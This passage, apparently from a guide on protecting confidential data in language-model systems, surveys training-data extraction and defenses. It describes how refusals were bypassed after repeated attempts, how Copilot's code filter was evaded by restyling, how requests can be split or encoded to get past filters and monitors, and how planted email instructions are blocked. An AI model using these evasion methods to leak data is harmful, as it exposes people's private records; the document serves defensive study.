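Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) showed in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that an output filter can check answers against a huge training set. Before the model adds each token, their method, MemFree decoding, checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence on a stored list from the training data. If it would, the software rules the token out and the model uses the next most likely one. This lets the answer continue, whereas a filter that rejects whole answers might leave the user with nothing.

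The list has to be compact and fast to search, so Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter. This is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a sequence, the software applies several hash functions, formulas that turn the text into positions in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a sequence, it calculates the same positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the sequence isn't on the list. If all of them are 1, the sequence is probably on the list, although other entries may have set the same bits by coincidence. A Bloom filter therefore never misses a stored sequence but sometimes blocks an innocent one. For a false-alarm rate f, it needs

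bits per sequence = −ln f / (ln 2)², hash functions = bits per sequence × ln 2

With f = 1%, the filter needs 9.6 bits per sequence and seven hash functions. GPT-Neo's training data, a public collection called the Pile, contains about 800 gigabytes of text. Ippolito and colleagues stored only the ten-token sequences that occurred at least ten times, because models are most likely to memorize repeated text. Their filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, whereas storing every sequence would have required 40.5 gigabytes. Looking up 10,000 sequences took about 50 milliseconds.

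The largest GPT-Neo model reproduced more than 12,000 test passages exactly without the filter and four with it. Those four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, so their sequences weren't on the filter's list. This matters for confidential data because a private record may occur only once or twice. A hospital would have to store every sequence from its records, which is practical because its collection would be much smaller than the Pile.

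### Why near copies still appeared

After MemFree rules out a token, the model can change one word and then return to the memorized text. Counting words instead of tokens, suppose the filter protects Maria Keller's record and the model has memorized it. It could still write:

> Maria Keller, aged 46, came to the ward on 3rd May with pancreatitis from heavy drinking. She lost her post in April.

The model has changed "3" to "3rd" and "job" to "post", so no run of ten words matches the original, but every fact is still there.

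In the experiments, models inserted spelling mistakes, altered punctuation or replaced "and" with "&". Ippolito and colleagues compared the output with the original text using BLEU, a measure of text overlap from translation research that runs from 0 to 1. Larger models usually copy more closely, but with the MemFree filter the average score was about 0.6 for all four model sizes. The filter therefore reduced copying, but many answers remained close to the original. Without a filter, counting near copies as well as exact ones increased the number of memorized passages, at most doubling it.

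A stricter rule would block more ordinary writing. The ten-token rule already blocks fixed phrases such as the full names of laws. In a test set of US bills, 89% of the reference summaries contained at least one blocked sequence. The damage to each summary would be small, because only 3% of all sequences were blocked, including about 1% by coincidence.

### GitHub Copilot's filter for public code

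GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant that suggests code, already offered a similar optional filter that suppressed suggestions matching public code. According to GitHub's description at the time, the filter looked for matches of about 150 characters and ignored differences in spacing.

Ippolito and colleagues turned on the filter and tried to get Copilot to reproduce a famous function from the computer game Quake. Copilot stopped before completing it. When the surrounding code was in a different style, for example with French variable names, Copilot completed the function in that style and the filter did not block it. A French programmer could bypass the filter this way without meaning to. In other cases, Copilot itself made small changes in spelling, capitalization or spacing that were enough to avoid a match.

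These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the filter failed. To test whether other models could restyle memorized text, the researchers gave GPT-3 and Google's PaLM the openings of well-known texts with altered spacing or capitalization. The newer of two GPT-3 versions closely reproduced the continuation of 30 of 42 open-source licenses when the opening was in its usual form, 25 when it was in lower case and 13 when it was in capitals. Both products have changed a great deal since 2022, but better models should restyle text more easily, as they do when translating system prompts.

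### Training text from ChatGPT

Copilot's filter checked the output. Many developers also rely on alignment, further training that teaches a model to behave as a helpful assistant and refuse certain requests. In 2023, alignment seemed to work well for ChatGPT. When Nasr and colleagues tried a standard extraction method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to a copied 50-token sequence, the lowest share of any model in the study.

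The researchers then found a type of request that made the model stop responding like a chatbot and produce text like that in its training data. With these requests, it copied training data about 150 times more often. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses, and 16.9% contained details they found in their collection of web text.

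This check could confirm only text that was also in that collection. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them, compared with 70 in the collection. Neither method would have detected the model reproducing a document that was never public.

A further test by Nasr and colleagues showed that alignment had hidden much of the model's memorization. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed only 3.5% exactly, although it had produced all of them before. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model without the chat training, completed 75%. A developer who gave this test only to the chat model would have concluded that it had memorized very little.

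### Patching an exploit and removing a vulnerability

Nasr and colleagues informed OpenAI on August 30, 2023, and published their findings 90 days later. 404 Media (2023) reported that by early December, ChatGPT was flagging that type of request as a possible violation of its rules. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) found in *Bye Bye Bye* that a variant of the request got past the filter and extracted training text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI extended the filter in January 2024.

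*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' own summary of their work, had warned that this kind of block is only a patch. It distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system, from an exploit, which is one way of using that flaw. The exploit here was the particular type of request, and the vulnerability was that the model had memorized training text and could be pushed out of its chat behavior. A filter on requests can stop the exploit, but the text remains in the weights, where someone else could extract it another way.

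They compare this with a firewall that protects a database by rejecting any input containing one specific dangerous phrase. Other inputs can still run as commands until someone fixes the program behind the firewall. The equivalent fix for a language model is much harder because it means changing what the weights contain.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, describes two attacks that undo alignment and recover thousands of training examples from commercial models. A fair test of a patch therefore has to include requests that differ from the one the patch was written to block.

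### Books from four commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe trying to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave a model the opening words of a book and, if it continued correctly, kept asking for more. If it refused at the start, they used a published attack that automatically tries many altered versions of the same request.

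They counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word:

share extracted = words in matching passages of at least 100 words / words in the book

The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel. The cost includes the requests for more text but not the attempts to get past a refusal.

| Model | Response to the opening request | Share extracted | Longest passage | Cost |
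|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Refused, then complied after 258 attempts | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | Complied | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Refused, then complied after 5,179 attempts | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 resisted longest and refused to continue after the first chapter, though it sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier. Google's filter against reciting copyrighted text cut off some of Gemini's answers in early trials, but the researchers found settings that largely avoided it. They caution against ranking the four models by these results, because each row is a single run with settings chosen for that model.

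Famous novels such as Harry Potter are also close to a worst case, because people copy and quote them all over the web, while a hospital record may exist in one place. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorized, and most runs still extracted no more than 10%. Claude produced at least 94% of four books, two of them out of copyright. A novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, yielded nothing, which is evidence that the other text came from training. Refusals and filters didn't reliably hold back memorized text in this study, but private records would probably be harder to extract.

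The measure also suits books better than records. It counts only passages of at least 100 words, so it wouldn't count an exact copy of Maria Keller's 22-word record. It doesn't count retellings either, so GPT-4.1 scored 0% on *A Game of Thrones* even though it wrote scenes with the same characters and much the same events. Exact wording is a large part of what copyright protects in a novel, but a retelling of a patient's record would still leak confidential data.

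Newer models have replaced all four, but they still memorize training data. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used programming test, in 2026 after finding that leading models reproduced its reference solutions exactly or almost exactly.

### A trained prefix that suppresses copying

Instead of filtering requests or answers, an operator can add a prefix to every request that makes the model less likely to copy its training data. Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues (2023) trained such a prefix in *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning*. The prefix is a list of numbers in the form the model uses internally for a token, so a person can't read it as text. Training it doesn't change the model's weights.

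The prefix was trained on 14,000 passages from the model's training data. Training normally lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. But whenever the loss fell below a threshold θ, the software adjusted the prefix to raise it. The loss settled near θ, so the model predicted memorized passages less well. At θ = 1, the model gives the correct next token an average probability of about e⁻¹, or 37%, which is usually too low to continue a long passage exactly.

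The next table shows the results for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters, using 1,000 other passages from the training data. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text outside its training data, and higher values are worse.

| Threshold θ | Passages reproduced exactly | Perplexity | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 45.0% | 9.21 | |
| 0.5 | 10.8% | 9.76 | 5.9% |
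| 0.75 | 2.2% | 10.27 | 11.4% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 10.78 | 16.9% |

The last 1% may not be memorization. GPT-2, an older model of similar size, was not trained on the Pile but still reproduced 1.9% of the same passages, either because the passages were predictable or because its own training data contained some of them.

The middle setting looks like the better trade-off, since it stops most of the copying with two thirds of the loss in quality. But higher perplexity doesn't show how much worse the model would do at a real task, which Ozdayi and colleagues didn't measure. The main results also count only exact copies, so a prefix that pushed the model toward near copies would look more effective than it was.

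The test used a simple attack that gives the model the start of a passage. Ozdayi and colleagues also developed a stronger attack, which raised extraction from the undefended model to 54.3%, but did not test the prefix against it. That attack requires direct access to the model, and anyone with it could leave out the prefix. The prefix is therefore useful only when the operator controls every request, and the memorized text remains in the weights.

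### Measures before and during training

The surest way to keep a record out of the weights is not to train on it. If the model needs the rest of the document, the operator can first remove the personal details with the same detectors that redact documents for a RAG system. The detectors will miss the same kinds of details here. An operator can fix a badly redacted document in a knowledge base within minutes, but reliably removing a missed detail from the weights may require retraining the model.

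Another measure is deduplication, which removes repeated text from the training data. Nasr and colleagues found that it helped only slightly in the Pythia models, which exist in versions with and without it, even though repetition strongly affects memorization. They estimated that deduplication reduced the total amount of extractable text by about 5% for the smaller model and by almost nothing for the larger one. They attribute this to the deduplication being too coarse. If it removes only whole documents that are nearly identical, for example, a paragraph that appears in a hundred otherwise different letters will remain in all of them.

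Some training methods can also limit what a model memorizes when an organization fine-tunes it on its own data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares several of these methods, partly on hospital discharge summaries. The best ones reduced direct memorization of personal details by only about 40%. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model, gave less protection as the models grew from one billion to eight billion parameters. For the larger model, a method that trains the model to prefer some answers over others reduced leakage more and hardly affected performance.

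These results give a hospital good reason to keep patient records in a knowledge base and leave them out of fine-tuning. The hospital can still use invented letters to teach the model its writing style.

### A model trained with differential privacy from the start

Differential privacy has worked better when developers apply it to all of training. In September 2025, Google released *VaultGemma*, a one-billion-parameter model that was then the largest open model trained this way from the start. In each training step, the software calculates how each text sequence would change the weights, caps the size of each change, and adds random noise to the total, so that no single sequence can strongly affect the weights. The noise does less harm when spread over many sequences, so Google used about 518,000 per step.

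Google tested its Gemma models with roughly a million samples of training text, giving each model 50 tokens from a sample and checking whether it produced the next 50. All the ordinary Gemma models had memorized some of the text, although the newer ones had memorized less. Google detected no memorization in VaultGemma, even when it also counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%.

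The protection considerably reduced the model's quality. The scores below are for school science questions (ARC-E), choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) and general knowledge (TriviaQA).

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

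Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Gemma 3's newer training methods probably explain some of its lead over VaultGemma, since VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and much of its design. VaultGemma's especially low score for general knowledge makes sense, because limiting what the model can learn from any one passage also makes it harder to learn facts that appear in only a few passages.

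VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, not to people or facts. Leaving aside a tiny probability of failure, adding or removing one sequence can change the probability of any particular training result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For seven copies together, the limit rises to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is too high to provide much protection.

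This would matter to a hospital that trained its own model in the same way. If Maria Keller's diagnosis appears in 30 letters, a guarantee for each letter does little to protect the diagnosis. The hospital would have to group all the text about each patient and limit each group's influence on the model, which would probably require more noise and make the model even less useful.

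## What theory says about the limits of filtering

A test can show that one filter failed, but a better filter might still work. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove limits that hold for every filter of a given kind. Such a proof applies to a system only if the system meets its assumptions, and much of the disagreement is about whether real systems do.

### Harmless answers that add up

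Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a filter that judges one text at a time. It passes any text in a permitted set and replaces every other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. They write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

The pieces e₁ to eₙ are all permitted, and the structure S is how they fit together. In the paper's example, w is a harmful program and the pieces are functions with ordinary uses. Someone who knows the structure can obtain the functions in separate conversations and combine them elsewhere, which produces the program even if the filter judges every answer correctly.

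Private facts can also be split into pieces, as with the ward plan and the nursing note that together revealed Maria Keller's diagnosis. The structure linking those two documents was just the matching bed number.

The attacker has to know the structure and which pieces to request, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that this can be a strong assumption. For example, a system that outputs single letters reveals nothing, even though every text consists of letters, because only someone who already knows the text can arrange them. The bed numbers are a much easier case for the attacker.

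The best reply is that a filter could judge a user's answers together. Glukhov and colleagues did not analyze such filters in detail, but they expected combined answers to get past them too. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal later tested the idea on invented private data in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025). They divided the data among several AI assistants so that no single assistant held a sensitive fact. In one scenario, the assistants' tables of names, purchases and insurance claims together revealed that a man with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring himself for one.

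| How the assistants decide | Sensitive questions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each reasons about the question alone | 31–39% (two of three models) | 64–76% |
| Each also guesses what the asker is trying to learn | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| All share their records, and any one can veto | 86–90% | 66–70% |

Sharing records blocked most of the harmful combinations without much loss of usefulness. The attacking model had a correct plan for combining the answers, so a real attacker might do worse. But the assistants in the last two rows had a list of the sensitive pieces, which a hospital would have to write itself.

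Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that monitoring across requests works only when a service can link the requests to one person. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports that a monitor covering many separate conversations reduced misuse, but requests split into parts could still often get past it.

The 2023 paper also contains a proof about disguised answers. Suppose the model can convert its answer into any code the user names, and the filter checks only the result. Any permitted text could then be a forbidden text in a code that the user can read. To rule this out, a filter would have to block every answer or none. This helps explain why translated leaks are so hard to catch, but the proof doesn't cover a filter that also checks the request, which may openly name the code.

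Glukhov and colleagues suggest getting around the problem by limiting the system to a small set of templates that staff have approved in advance. This could work for a billing assistant with 50 standard replies, but not for an assistant that has to summarize patient files.

### What an observer can infer

If harmless texts can add up to a secret, counting forbidden texts is a poor way to measure leakage. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring how much more confident an observer becomes in the protected fact. If the observer gives the true answer a probability of p₀ before the conversation and p₁ afterward, then

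leakage = p₁ log(p₁ / p₀)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is bits. Suppose a visitor thinks that Maria Keller has one of ten illnesses, all equally likely:

| What the visitor receives | Confidence before | Confidence after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of her record | 10% | 100% | 3.32 bits |
| A full paraphrase | 10% | 100% | 3.32 bits |
| The specialty of her ward | 10% | 30% | 0.48 bits |
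| The visiting hours | 10% | 10% | 0 bits |

The copy and the paraphrase now count equally, which they did not under word overlap. The ward's specialty also counts, although a filter for forbidden text would have no reason to remove it.

The factor p₁ in front of the logarithm keeps an increase from counting for much when the final probability is still small. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is ninefold, as is a rise from 10% to 90%, but the first leaves the observer almost as ignorant as before. The formula gives 0.03 bits for the first and 2.85 bits for the second.

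To try out the measure, Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, where they could read the attacking model's confidence in each option. An attack that asked only partial questions leaked between 1.5 and 2.4 times as much as an established method of getting past refusals, and it set off the safety filter less often. (One of the four comparisons could easily be chance.)

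Outside a multiple-choice test, the measure is hard to use. A hospital doesn't know what a visitor already suspects, and it would have to list every question whose answer it wants to protect. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) argues that, even in principle, zero leakage in this sense doesn't rule out a privacy violation, because a disclosure can still send data to the wrong recipient or for the wrong purpose. If the hospital confirms Maria Keller's diagnosis to her employer, who was already certain of it, p₁ equals p₀ and the leakage is zero, but she would still have a reason to complain.

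### The price of a leakage limit

Glukhov and colleagues then define what a defense must achieve. For every starting belief an attacker might plausibly have, and every choice of k questions, the expected leakage must be at most ε:

worst-case expected leakage over k questions ≤ ε

Nobody can check every combination of questions, so another proof bounds the total leakage when a defense controls each answer separately. If each answer leaks at most ε on average, k answers leak at most kε plus a term for how the answers depend on each other. This term is zero under some conditions, such as when the answers are independent given the attacker's starting belief.

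One defense that meets the limit answers at random. It gives the model's real answer with probability t and an empty answer otherwise, where

t = ε / (largest expected leakage from one question)

or 1 if the ratio is higher. Suppose the most revealing question leaks 3.32 bits and the hospital allows 0.332. Then t is 10%, and nine out of ten answers are empty. If the same limit has to cover ten questions, each can leak only 0.0332 bits, and t falls to 1%. Usefulness falls by the same factor, because an empty answer helps nobody.

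Because the limit applies to an average, it still allows some visitors to learn the whole diagnosis. With t at 10%, this happens for one in ten visitors who ask the most revealing question. Glukhov and colleagues offer this defense as an illustration, and it would make a poor product because most hospitals wouldn't permit such leaks.

The paper's more general theorem covers every defense that meets the limit. An honest user can learn a lot only if they want different information from the attacker, or if the answers make the attacker more confident in some permitted conclusion. A question about visiting hours therefore causes no difficulty. But if Maria Keller's nurse and a visitor both want the diagnosis, any truthful system that keeps it from the visitor also has to keep it from the nurse. Classifiers that read only the text of a request are one case of this problem.

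The nurse's case also suggests the best reply to the theorem, which is that a hospital can check who is asking. The theorem covers only systems that treat both people alike, so it is an argument against relying on the content of requests and answers alone. It leaves open how well a system could do if it could identify its users.

Glukhov and colleagues compare all this with the history of anonymization, where removing names proved insufficient and the field turned to differential privacy.

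### A filter cheaper than the model

Both Glukhov papers concern what a text reveals. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether a filter has enough computing power to recognize a dangerous request at all. Informally, their main theorem is this:

For any varied source of innocent requests, there is some language model and some source of adversarial requests that can make it produce harmful output, and no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

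The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers. Cryptographers have had designs for them since 1996, but their difficulty is itself an assumption. The theorem also assumes that the filter can't inspect the model's weights while in use and must let innocent requests through. "Harmful output" can be anything the operator wants to prevent, including the disclosure of a patient record.

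Ball and colleagues prove that such a model exists, but not that ordinary models behave this way, and they concede that the one in their proof is contrived. They argue that artificial-looking weaknesses have foreshadowed real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw people had considered theoretical. That is a fair reason to take the result seriously, but it gives little indication of how likely this particular weakness is.

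The encrypted instructions in the Grok case took little computation to decrypt, so they only superficially resemble the case in the theorem. Practical filters fail for much simpler reasons than the one in the theorem.

An operator can also design a system in which the assumptions don't hold, either by accepting only a few standard requests, so that the innocent traffic is no longer varied, or by using a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that an operator who trusted such a filter could use it in place of the model. This objection is weaker for confidential data, because a second copy of the same model can screen requests without receiving any documents. This separation helps somewhat even if neither copy is fully trustworthy, but it requires a second full-size model call for every request.

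Another theorem establishes limits on output filters, even those with more computing power than the model. It applies when harm is hard to recognize from the answer alone, as with a business plan that covertly excludes certain customers. The theorem is less relevant to an exact copy of a patient record, which is easy to recognize if the hospital has the original. Ball and colleagues also extend their argument to filters that edit requests, as query rewriting does, but the extension covers only limited kinds of edits and assumes that a suitable watermarking scheme can survive them.

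### Two hundred attempts

Nobody needs a contrived model to get past a filter that sometimes fails at random. The earlier calculation for 100 planted emails works for requests as well. If each request leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each request has an independent 2% chance of causing a leak, an attacker who makes 200 requests, the number in the *LeakDojo* tests, has a 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, chance of at least one leak. The attacker can expect four leaks over those 200 requests and has an even chance of at least one after about 35.

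Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, apply the same formula to training data. One passage in their tests had a 16.2% chance of appearing in a single attempt, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average. The usual test missed this passage because it makes only one attempt and always takes the most likely token. The formula agreed well with the observed results for 250 passages, with 1,000 attempts each.

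Repeating a request is an impractical way to extract a passage that the model has a very small probability of producing. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* calculates that extracting a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand requests per second.

The formula goes wrong when the attempts aren't independent. If the system always answers a given request in the same way, repeating it adds nothing. An attacker who learns from refusals can do better than the formula suggests. And a published figure of 2% is usually an average over many targets, which can hide large differences:

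| Where the 2% comes from | One attempt | 200 attempts on one randomly chosen record |
|---|---|---|
| Every record leaks 2% of the time | 2% | 98% |
| Half leak 4% of the time, half never | 2% | 50% |
| Two in 100 always leak, the rest never | 2% | 2% |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports such differences across 159 harmful requests. Success on each request rose with repetition as the formula predicts, but for most models the average over all requests rose more slowly because some requests hardly ever worked. An attacker who wants Maria Keller's record may therefore keep failing, while one who would accept any patient's record can try others and get close to the 98% even in the last row of the table.

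A limit on requests helps only if it caps the total number. At 20 requests a day, an attacker with a 2% chance of success per request has a 33% chance of succeeding on the first day and a 98% chance within ten days.

Monitoring can change the result more. Suppose the operator detects 10% of the attempts that don't leak and closes the account at the first detection. The chance that a leak comes first is

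0.02 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 17%

If a monitor detects only 1% of malicious requests and closes an account at the first detection, an attacker with one account has a 67% chance of completing 40 requests. Even at a 10% detection rate, an attacker with five separate accounts would have about a 60% chance. False alarms limit how strict the operator can be. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest requests, a nurse who asks 50 questions a day has a 40% chance of losing access on any given day, so it would be better to have someone review the flags before closing accounts.

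Operators can also reduce what each answer reveals. For a secret with K equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive a minimum number of requests for an attacker who accepts a failure rate of ε:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

Here I is the number of bits that one answer reveals about the secret. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, or about 30 bits. At ε = 10%, an attacker needs at least 26 answers if each reveals one bit, and 260 if each reveals a tenth of a bit. (Kaneko and Baldwin's simpler formula, log(1/ε)/I, is not a true minimum for a yes-or-no secret, since a single answer can reveal that completely.)

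In tests on seven models, which included attacks on system prompts, attackers needed about a thousand requests when they saw only the model's answers. They needed about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning. A cap of 200 requests would therefore give much more protection in a system that hides both the probabilities and the reasoning.

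### Worst cases and ordinary attackers

Critics of impossibility proofs can fairly object that few real attackers resemble the ones in the proofs. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, support part of this objection, although they also prove an impossibility result. They show that, for a model that can produce any text, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the rule. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, so a perfect filter for the words "Maria Keller" is possible, but it would protect only her name, not her diagnosis.

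Some rules fail the test, such as a ban on every program that would do something harmful when run. Any filter for those rules misjudges infinitely many texts. But most of those texts may never come up, so the proof sets no minimum error rate in practice. Real systems also limit the length of their answers. Amer and colleagues point out that a perfect filter then always exists in principle, although that doesn't help anyone find it.

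But they also show why a low average error can mislead. Let α be the share of requests that come from attackers, σ the share of those that get a forbidden answer past the filter, and λ the smallest loss from such an answer. Then

expected loss per request ≥ α × σ × λ

If an assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, 10 of them hostile, and its filter misses one hostile request in ten, the assistant leaks data once a day on average. The filter is still right 99.999% of the time if it raises no false alarms. If each leak costs at least $50,000, the expected loss is at least 50 cents per request.

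By the same formula, an imperfect filter that halves σ also halves this minimum loss. If the risk of detection discourages some people from trying, α falls as well. This deterrent probably works better on employees, who could lose their jobs, than on strangers with throwaway accounts. Filtering also helps more when the harm builds up gradually. Someone copying a whole knowledge base needs many successful requests, so slowing that person down protects most of the data. But a visitor who wants one diagnosis needs only one successful request, and the hospital can't undo the disclosure.

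Amer and colleagues recommend replacing promises that a system will "never" reveal something with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and kind of attacker. If the hospital with 10 hostile requests a day tolerates one leak a year, its filter can miss no more than one in 3,650 hostile requests, or about 0.03%. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues got past classifiers at least 71% of the time, so the hospital would need strong evidence that its own attackers are thousands of times less successful.

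## Access permissions and privacy guarantees

A filter fails when it doesn't recognize a leak attempt. Some other defenses avoid this problem by limiting what any request can achieve, regardless of its wording.

| Defense | What it guarantees | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Little beyond exact rules, such as a banned phrase | False alarms | Unrecognized requests and paraphrases |
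| Permission checks before the search | Documents closed to the user can't affect the answer | Keeping access lists correct | Misuse of documents the user may read |
| Data-flow rules | Labeled data can't go directly to a forbidden recipient | Some tasks become impossible | Indirect hints, such as which tools the assistant uses |
| Differential privacy | One document can change an answer's probability only by a limited factor | Less accurate answers, or fewer of them | Facts that many documents share |
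| Encrypted storage | A thief can't read the stored files without the keys | Decryption for every request | Whatever the model reads after decryption |

These guarantees hold only if the software works as designed and the labels and access lists are correct, and the Copilot fault showed that it isn't safe to assume this.

### The same question from two employees

Suppose a nurse and a porter both ask the hospital's assistant why Maria Keller is in the hospital. Every document has an access list of the staff groups that may read it. The software identifies each person from their login, not from their message, and searches only the document chunks that person may read.

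| | Nurse | Porter |
|---|---|---|
| Documents searched | Patient records, ward plan, visitor information | Ward plan, visitor information |
| Best match | Maria Keller's record | Her line in the ward plan |
| Answer | She has pancreatitis | She is in bed 12, but the documents don't say why |

The porter can reword the question, translate it or demand a copy of everything, but the record will still be missing from the context. If D_u is the set of documents that user u may read and q is the question, then

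answer = f(q, D_u)

where f stands for the search and the model together. Maria Keller's record isn't in the porter's D_u, so changing the record can't change the porter's answer, and this is true for every possible q. Repetition doesn't help either, because even 200 searches of the wrong documents reveal nothing about the record.

Permission checks also get around the theorem by Glukhov and colleagues, which covers only systems that treat everyone alike.

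The software should check access early in the process. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG defenses, concludes that checking late is far riskier. If the software first finds the five best matches in the whole collection and then removes the forbidden ones, the confidential text has already entered the system, and a later mistake can expose it. The porter may also infer from the number of missing results that records about Maria Keller exist. The survey found a sharp divide between fixed permission checks and filters that use a model to infer what a user should see. These filters have to interpret text, so they can make the same mistakes as other classifiers.

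Permissions on documents don't apply to a model's weights, which are the same for every user. In *Data Leakage*, the security company CrowdStrike therefore advises operators to audit what a model learned in training before giving more people access to it. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records and lets porters use it has bypassed its own restrictions on who can see those records.

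### Outdated lists, caches and mixed summaries

A search index usually holds a copy of each document's access list, and the copy can be out of date. Suppose the hospital updates its index at midnight and a nurse moves to another ward at 9 a.m. The assistant will keep showing the nurse the old ward's records for 15 hours. Mu and colleagues describe newer designs that check permissions a second time, just before the retrieved text reaches the model. If this second check uses the permissions in the original document system, it catches changes made since the last index update, but it requires one lookup per retrieved document.

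Every copy of a confidential document needs the same protection as the original. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* warns that when several groups share a vector database, one group's request may retrieve another group's data. It recommends a database that enforces permissions itself and keeps the groups' data strictly apart. The vectors need protection too, because attackers can recover much of the original text from them.

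Cached answers are an easily overlooked way around access permissions. To save money, an assistant may store its answers and reuse them when someone repeats a question. If the nurse asks about Maria Keller at 10:00 and the porter asks the same question at 10:05, a cache that compares only the questions will give the porter the diagnosis without any search. The software can prevent this by reusing an answer only for people with the same permissions, but it will then reuse fewer answers.

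Summaries that draw on several documents need new access lists. The safe rule is to admit only people who may read every source:

readers of summary = readers of source 1 ∩ readers of source 2 ∩ …

If a summary draws on two sources, one that doctors and nurses may read and another that nurses and porters may read, only nurses may read the summary. A summary of many sources can end up with no permitted readers. For example, if each nurse can see only one ward's records, there might be nobody who may read a report on 40 wards, so someone with authority over the data would have to approve its release.

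The rule doesn't solve the bed 12 problem, where a porter is allowed to read both the ward plan and the anonymous nursing notes but shouldn't be able to connect them. For such cases, OWASP recommends reviewing the combined data, a review that takes human judgment. *Permit* (2026) similarly criticizes document-level filtering for giving little assurance about how the model uses the information it receives.

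An assistant also makes careless permissions more dangerous. A salary list that is open to all staff may go unnoticed in an obscure folder for years, but a good search engine will find it the first time someone asks about pay.

### Rules for where data can go

Permission checks don't stop planted instructions like those in the stranger's email, so operators need another defense to control what the assistant can do with data after reading it.

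Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft that puts two labels on every piece of data. One label lists who may read the data, and the other records whether it comes from a trusted source. Anything the model writes inherits the strictest labels in its context. Before the assistant uses a tool, ordinary software checks two rules:

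- The assistant may take a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision.
- It may send data only to people who are on the data's list of readers.

The stranger's instruction to send out patient details breaks both rules, however it is worded. Encrypting the instruction, as in the Grok attack, wouldn't get around the rules if the labels work correctly, because the decrypted text would still be labeled untrusted.

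If these rules were applied in the simplest way, an email assistant could no longer send anything after reading one message from outside, because its whole context would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text under a name and showing the main model only the name.

Suppose the nurse asks the system to send the head nurse a summary of the three newest emails. The main model chooses the steps and the recipient without seeing the emails. A second model, which can't use any tools, writes the summary, and the main model passes it on by name without reading it. An instruction planted in one of the emails may corrupt the summary, but it can't change who receives it.

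Some tasks don't fit this pattern. If the nurse says "do whatever is due today on my to-do list", the main model has to know what is on the list before it can choose a tool. FIDES can have the second model answer a narrow question about the hidden text, for example with only yes or no. The main model then receives one bit from an untrusted source, which is too little to carry a planted instruction, so an operator may decide to permit it.

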